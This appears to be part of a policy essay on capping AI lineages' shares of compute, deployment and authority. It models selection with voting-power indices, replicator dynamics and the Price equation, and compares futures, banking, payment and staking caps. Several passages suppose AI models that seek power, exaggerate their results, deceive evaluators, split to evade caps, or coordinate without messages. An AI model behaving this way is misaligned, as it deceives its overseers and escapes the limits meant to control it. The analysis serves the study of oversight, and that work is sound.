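Authority is the closest of the four measures to what people fear, but it is also where a simple percentage can be most misleading, because a lineage's share of votes is not the same as its share of power.

Suppose five lineages advise on a decision that needs 51 of 100 votes. One has 40 votes and the other four have 15 each. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts the winning coalitions that would lose without a given lineage. That lineage's power is its count divided by the sum of the counts for all five.

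| Winning coalition | Number of such coalitions | Times the largest is decisive | Times a small member is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest and one small | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Largest and two small | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Largest and three small | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Four small | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 14 | 8 |

The largest lineage has 40 per cent of the votes but about 64 per cent of the power, because it accounts for 14 of the 22 cases in which a lineage's vote is decisive. It can win with any single ally, while its rivals can beat it only if all four unite.

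The reverse can also happen, as when three lineages have 49, 49 and 2 votes. Any two can win together, but none can win alone, so both members of each of the three winning pairs are decisive. When all three vote together, none is decisive, because any one could leave without changing the result. Each lineage therefore accounts for two of the six instances in which a lineage is decisive, and the one with 2 votes has as much power as those with 49.

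Lowering a cap may therefore have no effect, or a very large one. Suppose the regulator makes the lineage with 40 votes give up some of them and divides those equally among the other four lineages. At 35 votes, it still has 64 per cent of the power, because its 35 votes plus another lineage's 16.25 are enough to win. At 34, it needs two allies instead of one, and its power falls to 38 per cent (10 decisive positions out of 26).

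The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is a strong assumption for AI systems. If one of the lineages with 15 votes always votes with the largest, the pair has 55 votes and wins every time. On the other hand, a lineage whose instances serve rival clients may not vote as a bloc.

Most authority is exercised without a vote. A bank might have a model recommend whether to approve each loan but leave the formal decision to a human officer. If officers overrule the model in only 20 of 1,000 cases, it might be determining almost all the outcomes, or the officers might simply agree with it. The bank could find out by asking officers to judge the same cases without seeing the recommendations. If they would have decided 150 cases differently from the model, but overruled it in only 20, then the model determined the outcome in 130 cases, or 13 per cent.

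Some of the necessary records already exist. Ansari finds that at least three major providers offer tools to control which actions an agent may take. These records show what an agent is allowed to do, but measuring how much people defer to it would require tests like the bank's.

Authority is much harder to add up across society because a loan, a court ruling and control of a power station have no common unit. People and organisations still formally hold nearly all of it, and a world total would be mostly guesswork. Capping authority within particular institutions makes more sense. A country could, for example, bar any lineage from advising on more than a third of its benefit claims or controlling more than a fifth of its electricity supply.

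### Turning one advantage into another

A lineage that has reached a cap on compute can try to get more out of the compute it has. Suppose it holds 40 per cent of compute and finds an algorithm that does twice as much work per operation. If its rivals don't find the algorithm too, the lineage's share of the work done rises to 80/140, or 57 per cent. The regulator would have to lower the compute cap to 25 per cent to bring that share back to 40 per cent. *Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that better algorithms may require tighter limits over time, or make the amount of compute largely irrelevant.

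Data can have a similar effect. A lineage that serves most hospitals can learn from their cases, and its rivals can't catch up just by buying more chips. A cap on compute wouldn't affect this advantage, although a cap on deployment might.

Money is the most flexible advantage, because its owner can turn it into almost any of the others. For example, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. A compute cap could block such a deal, but the company could still spend the money on exclusive data, skilled staff, shares in other AI companies or political campaigns.

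Influencing the rules may be the easiest way for a developer to avoid the cap. If the cap had been 20 per cent of the five developers' combined compute, OpenAI would have had to give up about 37 per cent of its compute at the end of 2025. If it had persuaded the regulator to use the world total instead, it wouldn't have had to give up any. Changing the definition of a lineage could have as large an effect. The denominator and the definition therefore need at least as much protection from lobbying as the percentage.

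A single composite score would count every kind of advantage, but if it is an average, small shares of some can hide a very large share of another. A lineage with 70 per cent of authority and 3 per cent each of compute, deployment and wealth would average just under 20 per cent. It would pass a composite cap of 20 per cent while making most of society's decisions. Changing the weights would help in this case, but people would disagree about what the weights should be, and companies could lobby over them.

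Separate caps would catch this lineage, but four caps of 40 per cent would miss one with 39 per cent on every measure. Using more measures also makes an error more likely. If each of the four had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly putting a lineage over its cap, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false result would be 19 per cent. Four caps also wouldn't stop a lineage from gaining through better algorithms or exclusive data, unless those gains showed up in one of the four measures.

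Separate caps are still the better choice, but the regulator doesn't need all four at the start. It could set a firm cap on compute, where the records are best, and let individual institutions cap the authority they give to any one lineage. Deployment and wealth are too hard to measure for automatic penalties, but a sharp rise in either could trigger an investigation. A high average across all four measures could also trigger one, which would bring the lineage with 39 per cent of each to the regulator's attention.

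## Whether a share cap stops selection

Even if a regulator knew every lineage and measured its compute perfectly, a share cap would stop only part of the selection among AIs. How much it stops depends on the number of lineages, and on whether the worrying trait belongs to one lineage or to several. A simple version of the cap would have the regulator do the following at the end of each quarter:

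1. Work out the shares that the lineages would hold without a cap, using the replicator equation.
2. Cut any share above the cap down to the cap.
3. Hand the excess to the lineages below the cap, in proportion to their shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no share exceeds the cap.

The repetition is necessary because one lineage's excess can push another over the cap. Here is a 30 per cent cap applied to four lineages.

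| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a cap | 50% | 28% | 12% | 10% |
| After one round | 30% | 39.2% | 16.8% | 14% |
| After two rounds | 30% | 30% | 21.8% | 18.2% |

The regulator could instead order the lineages above the cap to switch chips off. The final shares would be the same, since either method leaves the ratio between the third and fourth lineages unchanged. But the total compute in use would fall by 45 per cent.

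Biologists seem not to have studied populations with capped shares, but machine learning uses the same arithmetic. Warmuth and Kuzmin (2008), in *Randomized Online PCA Algorithms with Regret Bounds that are Logarithmic*, describe a program that draws on many sources of predictions, called "experts". It gives each expert a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After every round it multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller the worse the expert did, then rescales the weights, much as selection multiplies shares by growth factors. It then caps the weights by the rule above. In their example, weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 under a cap of 1/2 become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Of all the weights that obey the cap, these are the closest to the uncapped ones by a standard measure called relative entropy, so the rule changes the outcome of competition as little as possible.

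### Where the shares end up

No published source seems to work out what this rule leads to when lineages have constant growth factors, so the derivation below is original. The numerical examples are also original unless credited to a source.

If all compute is in use and no lineage may hold more than a share c, there must be at least 1/c lineages. If there are exactly 1/c, each must hold exactly c. For example, four lineages under a 25 per cent cap will each hold 25 per cent, however fast any of them could otherwise grow, so selection between them stops.

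With more than 1/c lineages, we can compare any two with different growth factors. While the faster one is below the cap, the ratio of its share to the slower one's is multiplied every quarter by at least the ratio of their growth factors. Step 3 can't prevent this, because it scales up all uncapped lineages equally, and step 2 can only reduce the slower one. Since the faster lineage's share can never exceed c, either it reaches the cap or the slower lineage's share shrinks towards zero. This is true of every pair, so as many of the fastest lineages reach the cap as the total allows. The next fastest gets any remainder, and the shares of the rest shrink towards zero.

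The table shows the final shares of six lineages, whatever shares they start with.

| Lineage | Growth factor | No cap | 25% cap | 30% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 100% | 25% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0% | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0% | 25% | 30% |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These end states can take decades to reach. From an equal start under the 25 per cent cap, lineages 1, 2 and 3 reach the cap after 5, 8.25 and 16.5 years. Lineage 4 takes about 61 years to reach 22.5 per cent, because it is only slightly faster than lineage 5.

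Under a 25 per cent cap, a lineage only has to be among the four fastest-growing to survive in the long run, rather than the fastest. Warmuth and Kuzmin chose their cap for this reason. They wanted a program that did nearly as well as the best group of experts, and they show that under a cap of 1/d the best possible weights give 1/d to each of the d best experts. They also prove that, however the experts perform, a suitably tuned program's expected loss exceeds the best group's by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the group's loss. This holds even when performance varies from round to round, so the derivation above may not depend too heavily on constant growth factors.

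The change reduces some of the pressure on the leaders to grow quickly. A lineage stays at the cap as long as it grows faster than the average of the uncapped lineages, which in the long run means faster than lineage 4. The owner of lineage 1 could give up almost three percentage points of quarterly growth, spend the money on safety testing, and keep its full 25 per cent share. Without a cap, giving up just over one point would let lineage 2 overtake it.

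The cap does not relieve this pressure on lineages 4 and 5. If the owner of lineage 5 found a dishonest practice that raised its growth factor from 1.06 to 1.08, lineage 5 would eventually displace lineage 4, whose owner would then have a strong reason to copy the practice. Hendrycks's worry about firms that lose business by refusing to cut corners therefore still applies under a cap, but mainly to the lineages competing for fourth place.

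### What happens to the excess

The rule assumes that a capped lineage loses its excess for good, but its owner might sell the surplus chips, invest the proceeds, and buy chips back if the lineage later fell below the cap.

Warmuth and Kuzmin note a similar difference between two ways of updating capped weights. The program can start each round from the last round's capped weights, or it can go back to the original weights, apply all past results, and cap only at the end. The two methods agree without a cap, but adding one usually makes their results differ.

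The difference could be large for lineages. Suppose a 60 per cent cap applies to C and D, which started level and grew by 10 and 5 per cent a quarter, and they swap growth rates after twelve years. If C has given up its excess permanently, its share starts falling in the next quarter. But if its owner has kept the excess where it earns the same returns as the lineage, and can draw on it freely, C stays at 60 per cent for nearly ten more years. A cap on compute alone would let the owner do this, so it could leave an old leader in place long after a better rival had appeared.

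### Lineages and traits

Several lineages can have the same trait, and a cap on each lineage's share doesn't limit the total compute those lineages hold. Harris defines a trait as any set of programs and treats a lineage as one kind of heritable trait.

Suppose three of the six lineages seek power, meaning that they tend to acquire more money and authority than their tasks require. All three are among the fastest four. If all six lineages start with equal shares, the power-seeking ones begin with 50 per cent of compute and end up with 75 per cent under the 25 per cent cap. Without a cap, they end up with all of it if lineage 1 seeks power and none of it if lineage 1 doesn't. In the second case, the cap makes the result much worse, because it raises their final share from zero to 75 per cent.

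Nobody is likely to know in advance which lineage is harmless. If each of the top four is equally likely to be the harmless one, power-seeking has a three-in-four chance of taking over without a cap, so its expected share is 75 per cent. With the cap, its share is certain to be 75 per cent.

The cap is an improvement on the gamble if the three lineages would obstruct one another, or if the harmless lineage could use its 25 per cent to expose them. Shulman's suggestion that separate groups of copies could enforce a treaty counts somewhat against this view. If 75 per cent is nearly as bad as 100, the gamble is better because it leaves a one-in-four chance of avoiding power-seeking altogether.

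The cap has a larger advantage in this comparison if power-seeking itself makes a lineage grow faster, because the fastest lineage is then more likely to have the trait. If lineages 1, 2 and 3 were certain to be the power-seekers, the cap would reduce their final share from 100 to 75 per cent. A 20 per cent cap would reduce it to 60 per cent, and a cap of one-sixth would hold it at the original 50. Whenever 1/c is a whole number, the trait's final share is the fraction of the fastest 1/c lineages that have it. If that fraction is 1, the cap gives no protection against the trait. It would still prevent the single-lineage takeover in Harris's theorem, but four fast power-seeking lineages would take over together.

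A trait can also spread without contributing to growth. Lineages 2, 3 and 4 might grow quickly because their owners have cheap electricity, and power-seeking would spread along with them. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, calls the biological version a class effect, in which a useless or slightly harmful gene becomes more common because it happens to be over-represented among individuals that are thriving for other reasons. Gardner separates such effects from natural selection proper. The distinction would help a regulator understand why a trait was spreading, but a share cap applies in the same way to both cases.

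Even when every lineage's share is fixed, a trait can spread if models that lack it produce successors that have it. Harris calls this immigration, and points out that the growth formula for lineages doesn't work for traits in general because of it. Suppose the three power-seeking lineages have reached 75 per cent of compute, and that each quarter 1 per cent of the compute still held by harmless models in the fourth lineage passes to power-seeking successors. If those successors never produce harmless models, power-seeking models will hold about 85 per cent after 50 quarters, with all four lineages still at the cap.

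### Selection inside a lineage

The Price equation, which Harris uses for a single population, also has a two-level form that separates competition between groups from competition within them. In the notation of *The Price Equation Program*,

change in average p = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

Here the groups are lineages. For each lineage, p is the fraction of its compute that runs models with some trait, Δp is the change in that fraction over the quarter, and w is the lineage's growth factor divided by the average growth factor. Growth has to be measured after any cut the regulator makes. Cov is the covariance and E is the average, both weighted by the lineages' shares. The first term measures selection between lineages, since the covariance is positive if lineages with more of the trait gain share from the others. The second term averages the changes within lineages.

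If a cap holds every lineage's share constant, w equals 1 for all of them and the first term is zero. The second term can be as large as before.

Suppose lineages X and Y each hold half of all compute. Power-seeking variants run on 80 per cent of X's compute and 20 per cent of Y's. In both lineages, these variants have a quarterly growth factor of 1.10 and the others have a factor of 1.00. Without a cap, X therefore grows by 8 per cent in the first quarter and Y by 2 per cent. A 50 per cent cap would keep the two lineages equal. The next table shows how many percentage points power-seeking variants gain in their share of all compute that quarter.

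| Source of the rise | No cap | 50% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Between lineages | 0.86 | 0 |
| Within lineages | 1.52 | 1.53 |
| Total | 2.38 | 1.53 |

The cap removes about a third of the rise. Power-seeking variants take about 23 quarters to reach 90 per cent of compute without the cap and about 30 with it, so here the cap delays them by less than two years.

Martins and Nomura (2026) warn in *Beyond formal equivalence* that the two terms of such an equation don't by themselves show the level at which selection acts, because differences between groups may come entirely from the individuals in them. Here, X grows faster than Y only because it contains more of the fast variants. The first term therefore doesn't show that selection acts on lineages themselves, but it still measures how much of the change depends on lineages gaining or losing share, which is what the regulator needs to know.

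### When competition between lineages is useful

Removing selection between lineages could do harm if that selection was holding a bad trait back. In biology, selfish individuals often do well within their group while making the whole group do worse. Gardner concludes that groups will appear designed for their own success only if something nearly abolishes selection within them, for example if all the members are clones. A share cap does roughly the opposite, because it suppresses competition between groups but not among their members.

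An AI company might give more compute to variants that report good results. Variants that exaggerate their results would then gain compute at the expense of honest ones in the same lineage, say by 2 per cent a quarter. But exaggerators would also do worse work, and customers would leave. Suppose a lineage with no exaggerators grows by 10 per cent a quarter, and growth falls in proportion to the share of compute that exaggerators use, reaching zero when they use all of it. If exaggerators use 80 per cent of lineage X's compute and 20 per cent of lineage Y's, X grows by 2 per cent a quarter and Y by 8 per cent.

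Competition between the two lineages then reduces the exaggerators' overall share by 0.86 points in the first quarter, while competition inside them adds 0.32, for a net fall of 0.54 points. With a 50 per cent cap, only the increase from competition inside the lineages remains, because X's unhappy customers can no longer shift compute to Y.

Even without the cap, exaggerators would eventually take over, because their fraction rises inside both lineages. To suppress them permanently, developers would have to keep founding honest lineages that could grow at the expense of corrupted ones. Models of how cooperation survives often rely on a similar process. In *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, for example, groups with higher average payoffs gain members from one period to the next, which can help a trait that harms the individual but benefits the group. A cap that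 held group sizes constant would remove that advantage.

Within a lineage, the owner decides which variants get compute, so how the owner chooses matters more than the cap. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, selection will favour both deception and ability. He suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgment. An owner could also run one version everywhere, which removes competition between variants until the next upgrade. Owners could adopt either measure without a share cap, and a cap wouldn't make them do so.

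### A levy that rises with share

Instead of setting a hard limit, a regulator could impose a levy that takes a larger fraction of a lineage's compute as its share rises. The arithmetic is easiest with log growth rates. A lineage's log growth rate is the natural logarithm of its quarterly growth factor, so a rate of 0.10 means growth of about 10.5 per cent.

Let two lineages have log growth rates of 0.10 and 0.05, and let the levy subtract 0.1 times a lineage's share from its rate. If the faster lineage's share is x, the shares stop changing when

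0.10 − 0.1x = 0.05 − 0.1(1 − x)

which gives x = 0.75. The lineages settle at 75 and 25 per cent. At that point the larger one gives up about 7.2 per cent of its compute each quarter and the smaller one about 2.5 per cent, which leaves both growing at the same speed. It makes no difference to the shares whether the regulator scraps the levied compute or returns it in proportion to what the lineages hold. Returning it in equal amounts would help the smaller lineage.

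A 75 per cent cap would lead to the same shares, but the two policies respond differently to change. With a levy of a times share, the faster lineage ends up with

1/2 + (difference in log growth rates) ÷ 2a

as long as this is less than 1. If the faster lineage raised its log growth rate from 0.10 to 0.12, its share would settle at 85 per cent instead of 75. At 0.15 the difference would equal the levy rate, and the slower lineage would vanish. The levy therefore leaves a large lineage with a reason to improve, but it can't guarantee a maximum share unless the regulator knows how far apart growth rates might get. A cap holds at any speed.

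With more than two lineages, the levy tends to keep more of them alive. A levy of 0.1 times share leaves the first five of the six lineages above with about 38, 29, 20, 11 and 1 per cent, and only lineage 6 vanishes. All six survive at levy rates above about 0.14. A rate of about 0.28 would bring the largest down to 25 per cent and leave the slowest with about 8 per cent, whereas a 25 per cent cap eliminates the slowest.

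### Guaranteed minimum shares

Slow lineages can still disappear under caps or weak levies, and minimum shares address this weakness. Losing a slow lineage would be serious if conditions changed and it turned out to be better suited or safer.

Machine learning has the same problem with rules that multiply weights by factors. *The Blessing and the Curse of the Multiplicative Updates* (Warmuth, 2010) compares these rules to evolution, with the weights as concentrations of species and the factors as survival rates. Good options grow exponentially, so a program learns fast, but they wipe out the other options too quickly for the program to adapt when the data change. A lineage with a quarterly growth factor of 1.10, competing against one with 1.05, needs about 63 quarters to rise from 5 per cent to half of the total, but 198 quarters if it starts from 0.01 per cent.

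Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, compare two ways to guarantee a minimum. Both start from the ordinary multiplied weights of d experts. The first method, projection, finds the closest weights that are all at least α/d, where α is a number between 0 and 1. The second, called fixed share, gives each expert a new weight of

(1 − α) × (multiplied weight) + α/d

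In effect, it takes the same fraction of every weight and divides the total equally among the experts. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues judge the methods by regret, which is the program's total loss minus that of a benchmark that may switch from one expert to another. They prove nearly the same upper limit on regret for both methods.

*Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) reports that the standard multiplicative method has no useful performance guarantee against a benchmark that switches experts, but gains one if every weight is kept above a small minimum. If the benchmark switches S times in T rounds, regret grows roughly as the square root of S × T, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero if switches are rare enough.

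For lineages, however, the two methods can lead to quite different shares. With the same growth rates of 0.10 and 0.05, a projected minimum of 1 per cent lets the faster lineage reach 99 per cent. A fixed-share rule with the same formal minimum takes 2 per cent of every share each quarter and divides it equally between the lineages. The shares then settle at about 83 and 17 per cent, because the smaller lineage keeps receiving compute even when it is above the minimum. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) includes a term of the same kind, −μ(nx − 1), in a model of competing strategies. Each of n strategies loses nμ times its share x and gains μ, and a proof in the appendix confirms that the shares still add up to 1.

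The next table compares policies that all hold the largest of the six lineages to about 25 per cent. Three of the lineages are power-seeking, and the two right-hand columns give their final share for two different choices of which three. The minimum in the last row works by projection.

| Policy | Final shares of lineages 1 to 6, % | Lineages 1–3 seek power | Lineages 2–4 seek power |
|---|---|---|---|
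| No limit | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 25% cap | 25, 25, 25, 25, 0, 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Levy of 0.28 × share | 25, 22, 18, 15, 12, 8 | 65% | 55% |
| 15% minimum | 25, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 55% | 45% |

In both cases, the cap is the worst of the three limits at stopping a trait from spreading, because it lets the fast lineages take everything the slow ones lose. The 15 per cent minimum works best, but it does so by fixing in advance who gets 90 per cent of all compute. It also protects bad lineages as much as good ones, and anyone who founded a new lineage could claim another 15 per cent.

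A small minimum alongside a cap might be a better compromise. With a 25 per cent cap and a 2 per cent minimum, the six lineages would end up at 25, 25, 25, 21, 2 and 2 per cent. This hardly reduces the power-seekers' total share, but it keeps lineages 5 and 6 available using 4 per cent of compute. In *Randomized PCA Algorithms with Regret Bounds that are Logarithmic in the Dimension*, an earlier version of their work on capped weights, Warmuth and Kuzmin mention an equivalent for experts, in which a program mixes a small equal weight into its current weights so that it can restart when the data shift.

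### Adding an instance cap

An instance cap can work alongside a share cap without much conflict, but each copy could become very large. If four lineages each hold 25 per cent of AI compute and may run 100 copies each, the average copy uses 0.25 per cent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025, which would give each copy the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s. Because the share cap limits only a lineage's total compute, a regulator worried about single very powerful systems would need a third limit, on the size of each copy.

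A limit on compute per copy might make the share cap unnecessary. If each lineage could run at most 100 copies, and each copy could use at most 0.1 per cent of all compute, no lineage could use more than 10 per cent. It would take at least ten lineages to use all the compute. These limits would conflict with a 15 per cent minimum share, because a lineage could use only two-thirds of the compute it was entitled to.

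A levy may work better under an instance cap, but only if extra compute brings diminishing returns once a lineage can't add copies. The faster-growing lineage would then lose some of its advantage as it grows. In the example with a levy of 0.1 times share, narrowing the difference in log growth rates from 0.05 to 0.02 would lower the larger lineage's share from 75 to 60 per cent.

An instance cap limits how many variants within a lineage can compete at once. A lineage with 100 copies can include at most 100 variants at a time. If it has only one copy, variants can't compete side by side, though new versions can still replace old ones.

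## Splitting to stay under a cap, and what existing share caps show

The results for capped shares assume a fixed list of lineages, but an owner whose lineage reaches the cap can start another. Under a 20 per cent cap, an owner with three lineages may hold 60 per cent of compute, and an owner with five may hold all of it.

How hard it is to split a lineage depends on how the regulator defines one. If a new name is enough, the owner only has to file a form and copy a file. If the regulator defines a lineage by descent of weights, the owner has to train a new founder from scratch, which takes a lot of compute but may still be worthwhile. Suppose the cap would otherwise take 10 units of compute from the lineage every quarter, and training a new founder uses 30. If the new lineage can hold what the old one would have lost, the owner recovers the compute used for training in three quarters.

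### How a cap selects for division

A cap can favour division even if nobody sets out to evade it, as long as some lineages divide more readily than others and their descendants inherit that tendency. The tendency might be a company's habit of spinning off products or, for agents that manage their own deployment, a disposition of the model.

In an invented example, ten lineages each start with 10 per cent of compute. Lineage Q has a quarterly growth factor of 1.10 and never divides. Lineage P would grow as fast, but it founds a new lineage whenever it or one of its offshoots nears the cap, and doing so lowers its growth factor to 1.08. The other eight have a factor of 1.05 and never divide. As before, the regulator gives any excess to the lineages below the cap. The table shows the final shares.

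| | No cap | 20% cap, P prevented from dividing | 20% cap, P free to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| P and its offshoots | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| The other eight | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Without a cap, dividing only wastes money, and P disappears. With a cap, P's family ends up with four times the share of a lineage that is better at earning. The process is slow, taking about 36 years for the family to reach 70 per cent, but P could also afford to spend much more on dividing. Any growth factor above 1.05 leads to the same final shares, so P could give up nearly five points of quarterly growth to pay for lawyers, duplicate offices and fresh training runs. A cap gives its leading lineages slack that they could spend on either safety testing or evasion.

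### Real and nominal separation

If a developer genuinely splits into five companies with different owners, they may undercut one another, change their methods and train models that grow less alike. Anyone worried about concentrated power should welcome that, but not a split into five nominal companies that share one budget.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether each would take business from the others. Suppose a customer pays P1 100 for a service that costs 60 to provide, and P2 could win the customer by charging 90. An independent P2 would gain 30, but an owner of both would earn 30 instead of 40, so it would tell P2 not to make the offer. It also helps to know who can move chips or money between the two, and whether both receive the same updates.

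Separate owners may not be enough, because copies of the same model can act together without exchanging a message. Suppose five unconnected firms let copies of one model bid for chips, and in auctions where low bids would benefit all five, each copy independently bids low 90 per cent of the time. All five will then bid low in 59 per cent of these auctions, and at least three will in 99 per cent, with no secret communications for an investigator to find.

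But Hanson's objection to Shulman, that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, applies here too. For example, five copies might all spot the same cheap batch of chips and bid up its price.

### Commodity position limits

American regulators of futures markets have dealt for decades with traders who split their holdings to stay under a limit. A futures contract fixes a price now for goods that change hands later, and a position limit restricts how many contracts one trader may hold. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) states these limits as numbers of contracts but derives them from shares of the market. According to Mondaq (2020), the limit for contracts about to expire is based on 25 per cent of the supply available for delivery. For later months, which have federal limits only in some long-regulated commodities, the formula allows 10 per cent of the first 50,000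 open contracts and 2.5 per cent of the rest. A market with 200,000 open contracts would therefore have a limit of 8,750, or about 4.4 per cent, and the percentage would be lower in a larger market.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on Positions* (2018) contains the aggregation rule, which determines when several holders count as one. A trader's total includes every account in which the trader controls the trading or owns at least 10 per cent. People who act under an "expressed or implied agreement or understanding" count as a single person. Anyone who holds or controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must also add them together. The CFTC overhauled the limits in 2021 but did not change the aggregation requirements, according to Akin Gump's *CFTC Staff Extends Relief with Respect to Certain Position Limit Aggregation Requirements* (2022).

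A Texas family's soybean trades, described in the federal appeals court ruling *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt et al* (Seventh Circuit, 1979), show how the rule works. The limit was three million bushels. The brothers Nelson Bunker and William Herbert Hunt each bought up to it, making trades of nearly the same size on the same days. Nelson Bunker then ordered 750,000 bushels in his son's name and another 750,000 for his three daughters. The children's bank accounts couldn't cover the purchases, so he transferred money from his own, interest-free. William Herbert's son also bought soybeans, both personally and through a family company, partly with his father's money. By April 1977 the family held over 23 million bushels, nearly eight times the limit.

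The court added the holdings together because of the matching trades, the shared money and the combined reports that an employee prepared for the brothers. It held that the CFTC didn't have to prove that they intended to exceed the limit or move prices. But the family kept the disputed positions until the contracts ended in 1977, and the appeals court ruled two years later. An AI lineage could do a lot with its excess compute during a similar delay.

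The court treated the family's central reports as evidence of a violation, but Chief Judge Markey, who dissented in part, couldn't see how the Hunts would stay under a joint limit without them. AI developers would have the same problem if a regulator decided that five firms were one. The firms would have to share their compute figures to comply, so the cap would push them into closer coordination. The regulator could avoid this by collecting the figures itself and giving each firm its own allowance.

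There is a way out of aggregation for owners who can show independence. An investor with 10 per cent or more of a trading firm can keep its own positions separate if all of the following hold:

- neither side knows the other's trading decisions;
- each uses a separately developed trading system;
- written procedures and separate premises keep their trades private;
- they share no employees who control trading;
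- their risk systems don't reveal one side's trades to the other side's traders.

Businesses that use futures to protect themselves against price changes can also exceed the limits. *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation from the futures industry trade association FIA, warns that lying in an exemption application is a felony. The CFTC's penalties for breaking limits in 2024 included $1.5 million for one company, $800,000 for another, and $500,000 for a marketing firm and its affiliate.

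In the CFTC's *No-Action Relief from certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2017), two groups representing asset managers complain that the clause on identical strategies includes no definition or metric, so their members can't tell whether they are complying. CFTC staff agreed not to enforce the clause unless a trader wilfully used matching strategies to circumvent the limits. FIA reports that this relief now lasts until the CFTC writes a new rule. The part of the law closest to what a regulator of similar AI models would want therefore requires proof of intent in practice, unlike the rest.

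### The American limit on bank deposits

A 1994 law prevents any American bank from buying another if the purchase would leave the buyer with more than 10 per cent of the nation's deposits. The law counts a bank together with its affiliates, so a bank can't avoid the cap by dividing into subsidiaries. But Fortune (2023) points out that the cap applies only to acquisitions, so a bank can pass 10 per cent by attracting customers and won't be forced to shrink.

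According to another article in Fortune (2023), a bank can also pass the limit by buying a failing rival, because the law allows waivers for such purchases. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had all exceeded 10 per cent by 2014, partly because of purchases during the financial crisis. The law then stopped them from making ordinary acquisitions for about a decade.

In May 2023 JPMorgan used the exception to buy most of First Republic, a failed bank in California. In the first quarter it already held $1.95 trillion of the $17.45 trillion in national deposits, or 11.2 per cent, according to *JP Morgan heading for highest ever share of US deposits* (2023). S&P Global (2023) puts the deposits JPMorgan acquired at about $92 billion. These would have raised its share to about 11.7 per cent if nothing else had changed.

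The government had a good reason to let the largest bank grow, because JPMorgan won a competitive auction and the agency that insures deposits wanted to limit its own losses. But a crisis is also when a big bank is most likely to have the cash for a large purchase, so the exception helps the biggest banks when their rivals are weakest.

### India's limit on payment apps

India's cap on payment apps' share of transactions covers growth of every kind, but it still hasn't taken effect for the apps that exceed it. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is a system for instant payments between bank accounts, which people mostly use through apps. In November 2020 its operator, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), announced that no app could handle more than 30 per cent of UPI transactions, measured over the previous three months. Apps already above the limit had until the end of 2022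 to comply. NPCI extended that deadline to the end of 2024, and then to 31 December 2026.

About a month before the deadline, a third extension looked likely. Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who expected one but said that NPCI hadn't decided. CIOL's *NPCI May Delay UPI Market Share Cap Amid MDR Uncertainty* (2026) reports that NPCI hadn't announced an extension.

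| App | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| All others | 14.9% | 23.0% |

At the same pace, Google Pay would fall below 30 per cent in about eight months, but PhonePe would take nearly twelve years. Newer apps account for some of the change. Outlook Business' *PhonePe, Google Pay Combined UPI Market Share Drops Below 80%* (2026) reports that two of them, Navi and super.money, had a combined share of 5.5 per cent in May 2026. NPCI has helped by approving new providers, and it plans to give smaller apps some features early. The cap may have encouraged these efforts, but the apps could have gained share without it.

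Enforcement would be gentle, because an app at the limit would stop accepting new users but its existing users could carry on. If PhonePe's volume stayed constant, the system would have to grow by about 50 per cent to bring PhonePe's share down to 30 per cent. Kawale (2026), in *BFSI Insight Summit*, reports that PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, told an audience he would protest against an order to stop adding customers but would comply.

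NPCI planned a 0.4 per cent fee on merchant payments above 2,000 rupees, partly so that smaller apps could afford to recruit customers, but postponed it in October. The fee may mostly help the leading apps. Khaleej Times' *Big to get bigger* (2026) cites an estimate that it would bring in up to $1.1 billion a year by March 2028, with about $900 million going to PhonePe and Google Pay.

The main clause of the 2020 circular limits the volume of each app provider but doesn't mention common owners, so it would let one group own four apps with 25 per cent of the volume each. Walmart, for example, is the majority owner of both PhonePe and Flipkart, the online retailer behind super.money. The two apps compete for users, so their shared ownership need not be a scheme to avoid the cap.

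### Lido's vote on limiting itself

People help secure the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger, by locking up its currency, ether, as a stake. Lido is a service that pools the stakes of many depositors. In June 2022 it held over 31 per cent of all staked ether, according to The Block's *Lido DAO begins voting on whether to limit its Ethereum staking dominance*, and critics considered this centralisation dangerous. The next largest holder, the exchange Kraken, had only 6.4 per cent, CoinGape reported.

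Holders of Lido's governance tokens then voted on whether it should limit its own growth. A yes vote would have committed Lido to slowing the inflow of deposits, and a second vote would have settled how. The Defiant's *Lido Voters Reject Limiting Growth In Key Move For Eth2* reports that less than half a per cent of the votes were in favour. The proposal therefore failed before Lido needed an aggregation rule or exemptions.

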